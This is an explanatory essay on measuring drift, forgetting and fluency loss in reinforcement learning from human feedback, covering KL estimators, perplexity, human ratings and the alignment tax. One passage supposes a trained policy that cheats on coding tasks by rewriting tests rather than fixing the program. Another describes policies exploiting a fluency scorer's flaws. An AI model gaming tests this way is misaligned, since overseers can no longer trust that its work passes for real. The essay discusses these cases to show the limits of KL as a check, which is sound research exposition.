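In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, training a Qwen and a Llama model of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every penalty strength they tried. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than GRPO's k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher (in relative terms) with k1 in the reward on maths and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. Llama scored 16% higher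 on maths but only 4% higher on science, so it isn't clear that the correct gradient is especially helpful outside the training domain.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that generate text by diffusion rather than autoregressively, found that training was stable only with k2. In its runs with k1 as the loss, the KL estimate fell far below zero, although true KL is never negative.

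These results mean that "we used a KL penalty of 0.05" does not fully describe a run. The run may have penalised the KL divergence in the opposite direction, or penalised nothing. The logged KL can still be right, since k1 and k3 are both sound as measurements.

### Choices that change the number

The choice of prompts matters most, because KL on the training prompts measures how far the policy has moved where the reward was pushing it and does not directly measure movement on other tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL measured on an old task's prompts limits how much reward the policy can lose on that task. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most the square root of half the KL per reply. A KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the loss to 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which is the full range of the reward, so the guarantee is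 worthless. A 2,000-token reply reaches 2 nats with a per-token KL of only 0.001 nats.

A developer can report KL per reply or per token. If training makes replies longer, KL per reply can rise even though the policy has changed no more at each token. KL per token avoids this, but a long stretch of predictable text can dilute a large change in a few important words. There are also two ways to average KL per token across replies. Suppose one reply has 100 tokens and a KL of 5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and a KL of 10 nats. Averaging the two per-token values gives 0.030 nats per token, while dividing the total KL by the total number of tokens gives 0.014. It is best to report KL per reply, KL per token and average reply length together.

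Sampling temperature can also bias the estimates, though less obviously. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The estimators work only if the tokens come from the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function warns that otherwise the result no longer estimates the KL in either direction. For example, if someone samples from the three-token policy at temperature 0.5 but uses the temperature-1 probabilities in the formulas, k1 averages 0.42 and k3 averages 0.11, while the true KL at temperature 1 is 0.20. The same mismatch arises in asynchronous training, where some replies come from an older copy of the policy. A quick check is to compare k1 with k3 on the same tokens. If they disagree by more than sampling noise, the probabilities probably don't match the sampler, or the policy has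 nearly abandoned a common token, as in the earlier example.

The last choice is which model to measure from. After several rounds of training, it could be the original supervised model or the model from the previous round, and the KLs from separate rounds do not add up to the KL from the final model to the original. For the verbal tic that grew from 1% to 60% of replies over five rounds at β = 0.5, the policy-first KLs from each model to its predecessor are 0.010, 0.025, 0.056, 0.101 and 0.123 nats, which add up to 0.31. The KL from the fifth model to the original is 2.09 nats, so a developer who added up the KLs between neighbouring models would underestimate the drift by a factor of almost seven.

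Some methods move the reference during a single run. Shah and colleagues mention periodic resets, which return the measured KL to zero without changing the policy, and *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a reference that follows the policy as a moving average. In either case, someone who wants to measure total drift needs to keep a separate frozen copy of the original. (Sullivan and Koller define drift relative to human language instead, a distribution that nobody can compute.)

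### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that KL on the training task predicts losses on other tasks. This ICLR 2026 paper is the source of the 96% figure that Lambert reports. They also argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning because it moves the model a shorter distance.

Researchers trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. Some copies learned by supervised finetuning, and others by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on six benchmarks of other abilities, such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their benchmark scores barely changed. The supervised models reached similar scores on the new task, but their benchmark scores fell much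 more, especially after training on maths. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern.

The researchers needed many more runs to find out what predicts forgetting than were practical with language models, so they used a small image network that had learned to label handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, and measured how much worse it became on clothing. Including checkpoints saved partway through training, this gave about 500 results per method. They then fitted a curve to see how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained.

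| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Start-first KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Policy-first KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The 96% figure comes from the image network. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise. Start-first KL was the best predictor. RLHF code doesn't usually log it, but policy-first KL predicted nearly as well in the image network.

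In a more direct test on the image network, the researchers worked out which mix of correct labels for each digit was closest to the network's original predictions, then used those labels for supervised finetuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that supervised finetuning doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and that the amount of forgetting depends on how far its target is from the starting model.

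The paper attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, meaning replies that the model has just written itself. These replies are already fairly likely under the model, so reinforcing the good ones changes it gradually, whereas supervised finetuning can pull it towards text it would never have written. In a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task, the two that used on-policy data caused less forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. The paper also supports this explanation with a proof that, for simplified policies and a pass-or-fail reward, training converges on the perfect policy with the smallest policy-first KL from the starting model. It acknowledges that neural networks do not generally meet the proof's conditions.

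### Replications and challenges

Several later studies agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found this in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. Supervised finetuning caused more forgetting even when the examples were correct answers from the starting model. Sampling fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of their settings, so the penalty did not explain why old abilities were preserved. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models learned a series of tasks with little forgetting under reinforcement learning, and that forgetting returned when supervised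 finetuning replaced it.

Two studies from late 2026 dispute the explanation. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match the predictions of larger ones. They separately varied whether the small or the large model generated the training text, which KL direction they minimised, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the lower learning rate, average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points. The source of the text mattered much less. The experiments used imitation without a reward, so they test the role of on-policy data but not reinforcement learning as a whole.

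Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran supervised finetuning in experimental setups that Chen and colleagues and an earlier team including Shenfeld had used. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 points on the old tasks. With settings chosen for both new-task performance and retention, supervised finetuning roughly matched an on-policy form of imitation on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, it still lost more earlier ability than the on-policy method, 9.9 points compared with 5.4. On-policy data may well help on some tasks, but part of the gap in earlier comparisons seems to come from how researchers chose the learning rate.

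Both studies are consistent with the claim that KL predicts forgetting, since smaller updates should also produce a smaller KL. Joshi and colleagues found no warning signs during training in the size of the weight changes or the training loss, which fits the weak results for weight changes in *RL's Razor*.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a study of ways to teach models new facts, challenges the claim about KL more directly. On one dataset, methods that produced a larger KL also caused moderately more forgetting. On another, a larger KL often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each correlation is based on only six models, so this is weak evidence against the claim, but it suggests that the claim may not hold across training methods and datasets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026)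 also argues that output KL does not fully predict forgetting, and finds that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal circuits than supervised finetuning does.

For now, KL on the training task seems useful for comparing runs that share a starting model and a dataset, but it isn't reliable enough to replace tests of the abilities the model had before finetuning.

### What KL cannot show

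KL depends only on probabilities, not on what the words mean. Suppose a model used to write "okay" 90% of the time and "OK" 10% of the time, and now uses each half the time. The policy-first KL at that position is 0.51 nats. If the model used to call a dangerous drug combination "unsafe" 90% of the time and "safe" 10% of the time, and now gives each answer half the time, the KL is also 0.51 nats.

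Models can also degrade by different amounts at the same distance. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on school maths problems and scored them for safety and helpfulness. Both scores fell as the per-token KL grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently once the KL reached about 0.3. Larger models kept higher scores at a given KL, so a threshold that works for one model may be too strict or too loose for another.

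Average KL can hide severe changes on rare prompts. If the finetuned model always answers one prompt in 10,000 with a reply that the starting model gave only once in 10,000 attempts, the KL on that prompt is 9.2 nats, but it adds only 0.0009 nats to the average. Looking at the highest per-prompt values as well as the mean would help only if the test set contained such a prompt, and a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none.

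A similar problem arises within a single reply. A contributor to *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspects that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain a model's longer-term plans. This is only an intuition, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose the starting model cheats on a coding task 1% of the time, by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program, and the trained policy always cheats but writes exactly as the starting model does when it cheats. The KL for the whole reply is log 100, or 4.6 nats. A slight change of style that adds 0.01 nats per token would add 20 nats over a 2,000-token reply, more than four times as much as the switch to cheating.

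## Measuring fluency and meaning

KL divergence can be the same for a harmless change of spelling and a dangerous change of advice, so a developer also has to examine the text itself. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. Meaning is harder to measure because a test needs something to compare the text with, such as a reference translation, a picture or a human reader's understanding.

### Perplexity and its two uses

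For a text of m tokens, t₁ to tₘ, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/m) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the scoring model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

Developers use perplexity in two ways. They can have an outside model score the policy's replies, where a high value suggests odd or broken text. Or they can have the policy score human-written text, where a rising value means that the policy is getting worse at predicting human writing. The two values can move in opposite directions during the same run, so a report of perplexity needs to specify which model scored whose text.

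### Outside models and repetitive text

Suppose an outside model gives each word of a ten-word caption a probability of 1/20, and the policy then adds the word "table" thirty times. The first extra "table" gets a probability of 0.01, the second gets 0.3, and the other 28 get 0.9 each because the pattern is now obvious. The perplexity of the whole text, which depends on the average log probability per word, falls from 20 to 2.6, although the caption is now useless. The total log probability gets worse, from −30.0 to −38.7, so the total and the average can change in opposite directions.

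Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles with GPT-2 Large. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text twelve times lowered average perplexity from 412 to 4.8, and perplexity did not rise for any text. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) also found perplexity unreliable with a newer scorer, Llama 3.1 8B. The paper disregards its perplexity scores because they did not match separate ratings of coherence.

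A few texts with enormous perplexities dominated the average of 412. When Wang and colleagues repeated only the final token, once, the average fell to 235 even though perplexity rose for 70% of the texts. A median, or an average of the logarithms, would be less sensitive to such outliers.

Perplexity also depends on the length of the text. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a sentence about the emperor Nero has a perplexity of 77 and the next sentence 188, but the two together have a perplexity of 61, because the later words are easier to predict with more context. If reinforcement learning makes replies longer, perplexity can fall without any sentence getting better. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity was fairly stable above 100 tokens, so it makes sense to compare long passages cut to the same length.

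Lower perplexity is therefore not always better. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) argues that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text. In its experiments, human text had a perplexity of 12.4 and a repetition rate of 0.3%. Text from beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, had a perplexity of 1.5 and a repetition rate of 29%. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that people prefer text with moderate perplexity. Recent work often adds other measures. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity together with the variety of words and the share of repeated four-word sequences. When picking the best score for one of its models, it excludes results with very low variety.

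Using the starting model as the outside scorer is convenient but causes a further problem. The average surprise, which is the logarithm of perplexity, then splits into two parts:

log PPL = H(π) + KL(π ‖ π₀)

H(π) is the policy's entropy per token, and the KL is also per token. Drift raises the KL, but a loss of variety lowers the entropy. In the earlier three-token example, the starting model's probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy's were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Under the starting model, its own text has a perplexity of 2.80 and the policy's text has 2.26. By this measure the policy has become more fluent, although it has only moved 0.2 nats away from the starting model and concentrated on the most common token.

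If a model scores its own text, the KL term disappears and only the entropy is left. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) uses perplexity in this way for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model answering prompts from a toxicity benchmark. Perplexity fell from 7.10 to 6.32 after supervised finetuning and to 6.25 after PPO, so the model's text became more predictable under its own distribution, mostly before reinforcement learning began.

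### The policy's perplexity on human text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo models with that of their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions consistently had higher perplexity, even on the conversations, which resemble the text they had learned to write. Training both versions further on each collection did not remove the gap.

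The RLHF models assigned their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own text, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The RLHF models also repeated phrases across replies. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of the replies on average.

This shows why higher perplexity on human text does not necessarily mean worse writing. A model that opens nearly every answer the same way must give a low probability to all other openings, including those that human writers use. The comparison also starts from the base models, so it includes the effects of supervised finetuning. Comparing the policy with the model from just before reinforcement learning would isolate the effects of that stage.

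A rise in perplexity on human text means the policy has moved further from human writing. The logarithm of this perplexity equals the entropy of the text plus the KL from human writing to the policy. Nobody can compute either term, but the entropy is the same for every checkpoint, so the change in log perplexity equals the change in KL. The 2017 negotiating model's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which is a KL increase of 0.07 nats per token. Like start-first KL, this measure mainly detects text the policy has stopped producing.

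### The translation game

Neither kind of perplexity compares a text with what it was supposed to say. In most RLHF tasks there is no single correct reply to compare it with, and Lee and colleagues designed their translation game to get around this. One round works as follows:

1. The first model reads a French photo caption and writes an English message.
2. The second model reads only the English and translates it into German.
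3. The first model's reward is the log probability that the second gives to the correct German caption. A simple policy gradient method, REINFORCE, makes high-reward messages more likely.
4. The second model learns from the correct German caption by ordinary supervised training.

Both models had first learned to translate TED talks, so the messages started out as English. The researchers had a human English caption for every photo but used it only for evaluation. They measured drift directly by comparing each message with the caption using BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the share of its short word sequences that also occur in a reference translation.

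They also had to limit each message to the length of the French sentence. Without a limit, the first model tended to send the same token over and over, and BLEU would have fallen because of the length alone.

The table shows BLEU on the photo captions. "Language model" means the reward included the log probability of the message under a separate English model trained on Wikipedia text. "Pictures" means the reward included a score for how well the message matched the photo, computed by a model trained to pair images with captions.

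| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, German reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With pictures | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With language model and pictures | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the German reward alone, the German improved by 8.2 points and the English fell by 14.8. When the first model was frozen, which prevented drift, the German still improved by 6.1 points, about three quarters as much. The constrained models did better in both languages, so improving the German did not require drift here. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of messages the models had to search.

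The language-model constraint accounted for most of the improvement, but it improved fluency more than meaning. One human caption describes "an old man wearing a black jacket". The model trained with this constraint wrote "a old man in a jacket", and the German also omitted the colour. Adding pictures restored the colour in both languages. Word counts on the TED talks show a similar pattern. When the human English contained a determiner, such as "the", the unconstrained model produced the same word 57% of the time, and the language-model constraint raised this to 72%. For adjectives, the constraint lowered the figure from 32% to 21%, and adding pictures raised it to 33%.

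During training, the version without pictures got a slightly better language-model score than the version with them, but its English was further from the human captions. Judging by fluency alone would have meant choosing the worse translator. The version without pictures also put quotation marks throughout its captions, probably because they are common in language models' training text. When a fluency score is part of the reward, the policy can exploit the scorer's flaws, so an evaluation needs a different scorer.

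Not every language model gives repetitive text a good score. In this game, the score for the unconstrained English got worse quickly, even though the output included strings like "table table table". The scorer was a small recurrent network, and the length limit kept strings too short for a repeated word to lower the average much.

Counting distinct words across a whole set of replies can also mislead, because the count can rise while each reply becomes more repetitive. On the TED talks, the unconstrained model used 4,657 different tokens across the development set before the game and 4,933 after it, but the average number per sentence fell from 17.9 to 13.6.

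BLEU has its own weakness because it compares wording rather than meaning. If the human caption contains "child", "toddler" loses as many points as "punk". Some of the measured drift may therefore be harmless rewording, but a fall from 27 to 12 alongside such garbled examples is clearly more than that. Later researchers have used the same game to compare remedies for drift, including the periodic resets of Noukhovitch and colleagues.

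### Fluent text with the wrong content

A system can also drift when it sends only sentences that people wrote. Jacob and colleagues' main experiment used a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders and an executor controls an army. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common orders that human players had written. Both models first imitated people and were then trained together by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning.

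After this training, the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one the order named. "Swordman" changed meaning more than other words did. Jacob and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" tended to win more often.

In one of their two measures of the change, they sampled orders that name a unit and recorded which unit the executor built. They then added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit across all unit types. The total was 2.98 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.98 with their proposed remedy, which trains the executor on several versions of the game at once.

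The other test replaced the trained instructor with one that only imitated people. The ordinary executor's win rate fell from 65.7% to 48.4%. Some of this loss must come from the imitator's weaker strategy, so not all of it is drift. The win rate of the executor trained on several versions fell almost as far, from 76.5% to 60.7%, so the unit counts are clearer evidence that the remedy worked. Swapping the partner is still useful when no one can list the correct response to every message.

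A programming mistake at OpenAI produced a more extreme case. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. Training on a reversed signal would normally give gibberish, because the policy would also gain by moving away from the starting model. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too, so the penalty still held the policy close to natural language. In effect, training was now maximising

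−r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The best policy for this objective weights each reply's starting probability by exp(−r/β), so the lowest-reward replies gain the most. Labellers were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

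This model would probably have passed a fluency test. Measuring its KL divergence from the starting model might not have revealed the problem either. If the starting model's rewards are symmetric about their mean, the optimum for −r has exactly the same KL divergence from the starting model as the optimum for r. Reading a few replies to harmless prompts would have exposed the problem at once. Ziegler and colleagues propose letting any labeller halt a training run, as workers can halt a Toyota production line.

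### Human ratings

The question that raters answer matters as much as the number of raters. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10 but stopped because good raters used the scale differently, and their scores shifted during training as they got used to the new model's output. Shifting scores are a serious problem for measuring drift, since a rater who gets used to odd prose will stop marking it down. Having raters compare replies from the old and new models side by side, in random order, avoids most of the problem.

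A comparison can still mix several qualities. One summary may be accurate but clumsy and another elegant but false, and two careful raters can reasonably disagree about which is better. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. For drift, it seems best to ask separately whether a reply is well written and whether it is true and answers the prompt. (Even then, a grammatical sentence can be hard to read, which psycholinguistic measures capture better than perplexity does.)

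Agreement rates should be compared with chance. On the Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, which is only 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two of the researchers agreed more often, reaching 48% of the way. The paper reports agreement between researchers and labellers on this task as 46% in the main text but 38% in the appendix.

Raters can also agree with each other because they share a bias. The labellers who preferred the trained model's copied summaries also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. No model wrote those sentences, so the result shows a bias in the ratings. Including a trivial baseline like this is an easy way to find such biases.

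### Fluency in Norwegian

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026; first released December 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning damages fluency in a language with little training data. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of Norwegian text, and used 1,000 English examples to teach it the format of a conversation. They then trained one copy by supervised finetuning on replies machine-translated from English. They trained another on the same prompts using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where a model judge graded the copy's own replies from 1 to 10.

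Samuel and colleagues had five native speakers compare replies to 100 prompts. In guidelines printed in the preprint, they told the raters to ignore accuracy, completeness, creativity and length, and to look for errors in grammar, spelling, word choice or punctuation, for awkward phrasing, and for expressions that sound translated from English. Raters could call two replies equally fluent. Before starting, each rater judged ten practice examples and discussed disagreements with the others.

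The raters gave the reinforcement learning model a 67.5% win rate against the model trained on translations, counting a tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties, so the model won roughly 51% and lost roughly 16%. It also beat its own judge, Mistral Nemo, 91.8% of the time.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning need not harm fluency, but the 67.5% is only part of that evidence, since the translated data could have been worse. An automatic fluency score measures fluency more directly. In a longer run with a stronger judge, the score rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 steps and stayed there for the rest of the run, which used about 60,000 training samples. The model trained on translations ended at 85.7%.

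Samuel and colleagues attribute the stability to on-policy data, because training on its own outputs never requires the model to imitate clumsy text. They also trained policies with eight different judges and found almost no correlation (0.07) between the judge's fluency and the policy's. The judge Qwen 2.5 14B scored 39% for fluency, but the policy trained with it scored 93.1%.

The reward did partly depend on fluency, however, because the judge's instructions asked whether a reply was easy to read and capped replies in English at 2 points out of 10. Reinforcement learning also didn't fully repair earlier damage. The final score was 91.0% when the 1,000 initial examples were machine translations, compared with 94.2% when they were English originals. The result covers one language and a policy that a KL penalty kept near a fluent starting model, so it doesn't rule out drift under a narrower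 reward or a weaker penalty.

The automatic score came from a model trained to rate corrected sentences above learners' mistakes, and original Norwegian above text translated into English and back. Where the raters agreed on a winner, the model picked the same reply 85.5% of the time. Individual raters matched the consensus 83.2% of the time, but that figure is inflated if the consensus included their own vote, since five people choosing at random between two replies would each match their own majority 69% of the time.

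The scorer gave low marks to replies in English, so the early rise from 87.5% came from the model no longer answering some Norwegian prompts in English, not from better Norwegian. The scorer was also trained on translated text as an example of bad writing, which could bias it against the model trained on translations, although the human ratings were less favorable to that model too.

General-purpose model judges can also favour the reply shown first, the longer reply, or text that resembles their own. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the order bias, and comparing replies of similar length helps with the length bias. For the bias towards similar text, a developer can use a judge from a different model family and check a sample of its decisions against human ratings. That sample should include replies from late checkpoints, because a judge whose decisions matched human ratings on the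 starting model's prose may not match them on prose that has drifted.

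## Measuring abilities lost outside the reward

A model can write fluent, accurate replies to the kind of prompt it saw in finetuning and still get worse at something else, such as translating French. Reading those replies won't reveal the loss, so a developer has to test other abilities before and after finetuning.

### The tax on a single ability

For an ability k, the alignment tax is

Tₖ = Sₖ(π₀) − Sₖ(π)

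where Sₖ is a model's score on a test of that ability. A positive value means that the policy π scores lower than the starting model π₀. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax in the same way, but for a whole set of tests at once.

Some of the difference between scores before and after finetuning will be chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 before and after RLHF. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 68.3% on a set of pronoun puzzles, and from 78.1% to 74.3% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. The drop on the puzzles is six questions out of 104, with a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be chance. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions and a standard error of about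 0.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop there.

These standard errors treat the two scores as independent. Both models answer the same questions, so a developer can usually do better by counting the answers that changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, out of n questions, then

tax = (b − c)/n, with standard error √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

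Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before finetuning, and afterwards gets 80 of those 700 wrong and 50 of the other 300 right. The tax is 3 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points if we pair the answers by question and 2.1 if we don't. Pairing also shows that 130 answers changed between right and wrong, which we couldn't tell from the 3-point difference alone.

Both formulas cover only the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Scores also vary between attempts unless the developer always picks the most likely token. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reduce this noise by averaging 32 attempts at each problem from AIME, a maths competition. Training is also random, so a second run with a different seed would produce a different model. The only way to measure that variation is to repeat the run. If three runs give taxes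 of 1, 3 and 5 points, the mean is 3 and the standard error is 1.2. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 8, so the evidence for any tax is weak.

### Choosing the tests

It helps to choose tests that vary in how closely they relate to the reward. If the reward checks answers to school maths problems, a different set of maths problems is closely related, and a lower score on it suggests that the policy has overfitted its training problems. Science questions are less closely related, since they need similar reasoning about different facts. Translating a sentence or keeping to a word limit is almost unrelated to the reward, so a loss in those abilities is easy to miss.

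The tests should also resemble what people do with the model. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Many public benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers, so they can show a tax that few users would notice and miss one that affects most of them. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) also notes that studies of the tax have measured text quality and benchmark scores, but not how well a model predicts human behaviour.

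Prompts, worked examples, sampling temperature, length limits and scoring rules need to stay the same before and after training. Two of the studies above reported different scores for the same unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on IFEval, which checks whether replies obey instructions such as a word limit. Zhu and colleagues got 73.9% with a lenient scoring rule, and Sun and colleagues got 64.3%. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 78.1% and 67.3%. A developer who takes the "before" score from someone else's paper could therefore find a ten-point loss that didn't happen, or miss a real one.

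Testing models with identical settings can still favour one of them. Ouyang and colleagues cut off each answer at the first line break, and scored answers to DROP, a reading test that involves counting and comparing, by their word overlap with the correct answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the correct answer is "25 to 44". If a model replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", only three of its twelve words match, and the answer gets 0.4 out of 1 on a simple overlap score. RLHF can teach a model to answer in full sentences, which would look like a decline in reading ability. Checking a few dozen answers that the scorer marked wrong is an easy way to find such cases.

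### InstructGPT and its pretraining mix

InstructGPT is still the standard example of the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues produced it by training GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions, mostly ones that customers had submitted. Labellers preferred the largest model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But the first version of the training, which used PPO with a KL penalty, lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

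The table gives results for the largest models when the prompt includes worked examples. The last column is for a version of RLHF that also included training on ordinary pretraining text.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
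| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

To mix in pretraining text, the researchers added a term to the usual RLHF objective:

γ × average of log π(z)

where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The new term rewards the policy for predicting such passages well, so the model keeps practising its original task while it learns the new one. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining passages for every reply and set γ to 27.8. This recovered everything lost on SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag, and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. Labellers liked the replies about as much as before.

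The recovery was less complete without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 in that setting, the RLHF model 13.1, and the version with pretraining text 15.2. The mix also undid some of the benefits of RLHF. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 19% of the time. RLHF raised this to 52%, but adding pretraining text lowered it to 29%. The drop was much smaller for the largest model, from 75% to 69%.

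Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with β raised to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. In these runs they measured the KL from GPT-3 itself, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose abilities they wanted to restore.

This is probably because the penalty applied only to replies to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covered a much wider range of language. Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that the pretraining data were critical.

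The table doesn't show how much of the tax comes from reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 went through supervised finetuning first. A model that had only supervised finetuning scored 35.1 on translation, which suggests that supervised finetuning caused about 5 of the 13 lost points. The estimate is rough because that model was trained for 16 passes over the example replies, while PPO's starting model was trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

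Training length also matters. When the researchers doubled the training of the smallest model with pretraining text, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. A single measurement halfway through would not have shown the decline.

### Do larger models avoid the tax?

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), though this test did not use reinforcement learning. They put fourteen example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each task. On two sets of programming exercises, this prompt made small models significantly worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They also used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there when it isn't. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last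 word of a passage, both methods lowered scores slightly, and the drop did not depend much on model size. The formatting of the passages changed the scores far more than the prompt did.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. Small models scored lower after RLHF, a decline the researchers call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than before when given no worked examples, and the same as before when given some. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that had already been finetuned on code. The researchers give "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

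InstructGPT does not fit this pattern. When trained without pretraining text and tested with worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model lost 10.8 points on SQuADv2, the middle one 10.0 and the largest 17.8. The largest model also lost the most on translation and DROP.

The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Bai and colleagues' seven benchmarks are multiple choice, where a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. InstructGPT's scores fell most on tests where it had to write the answer, and stayed the same or improved on some multiple-choice tests. Bai and colleagues' large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which also requires a written answer. But InstructGPT lost 3 points on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The two teams also used different prompts and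 human feedback, and Bai and colleagues had no separate stage of training on example replies.

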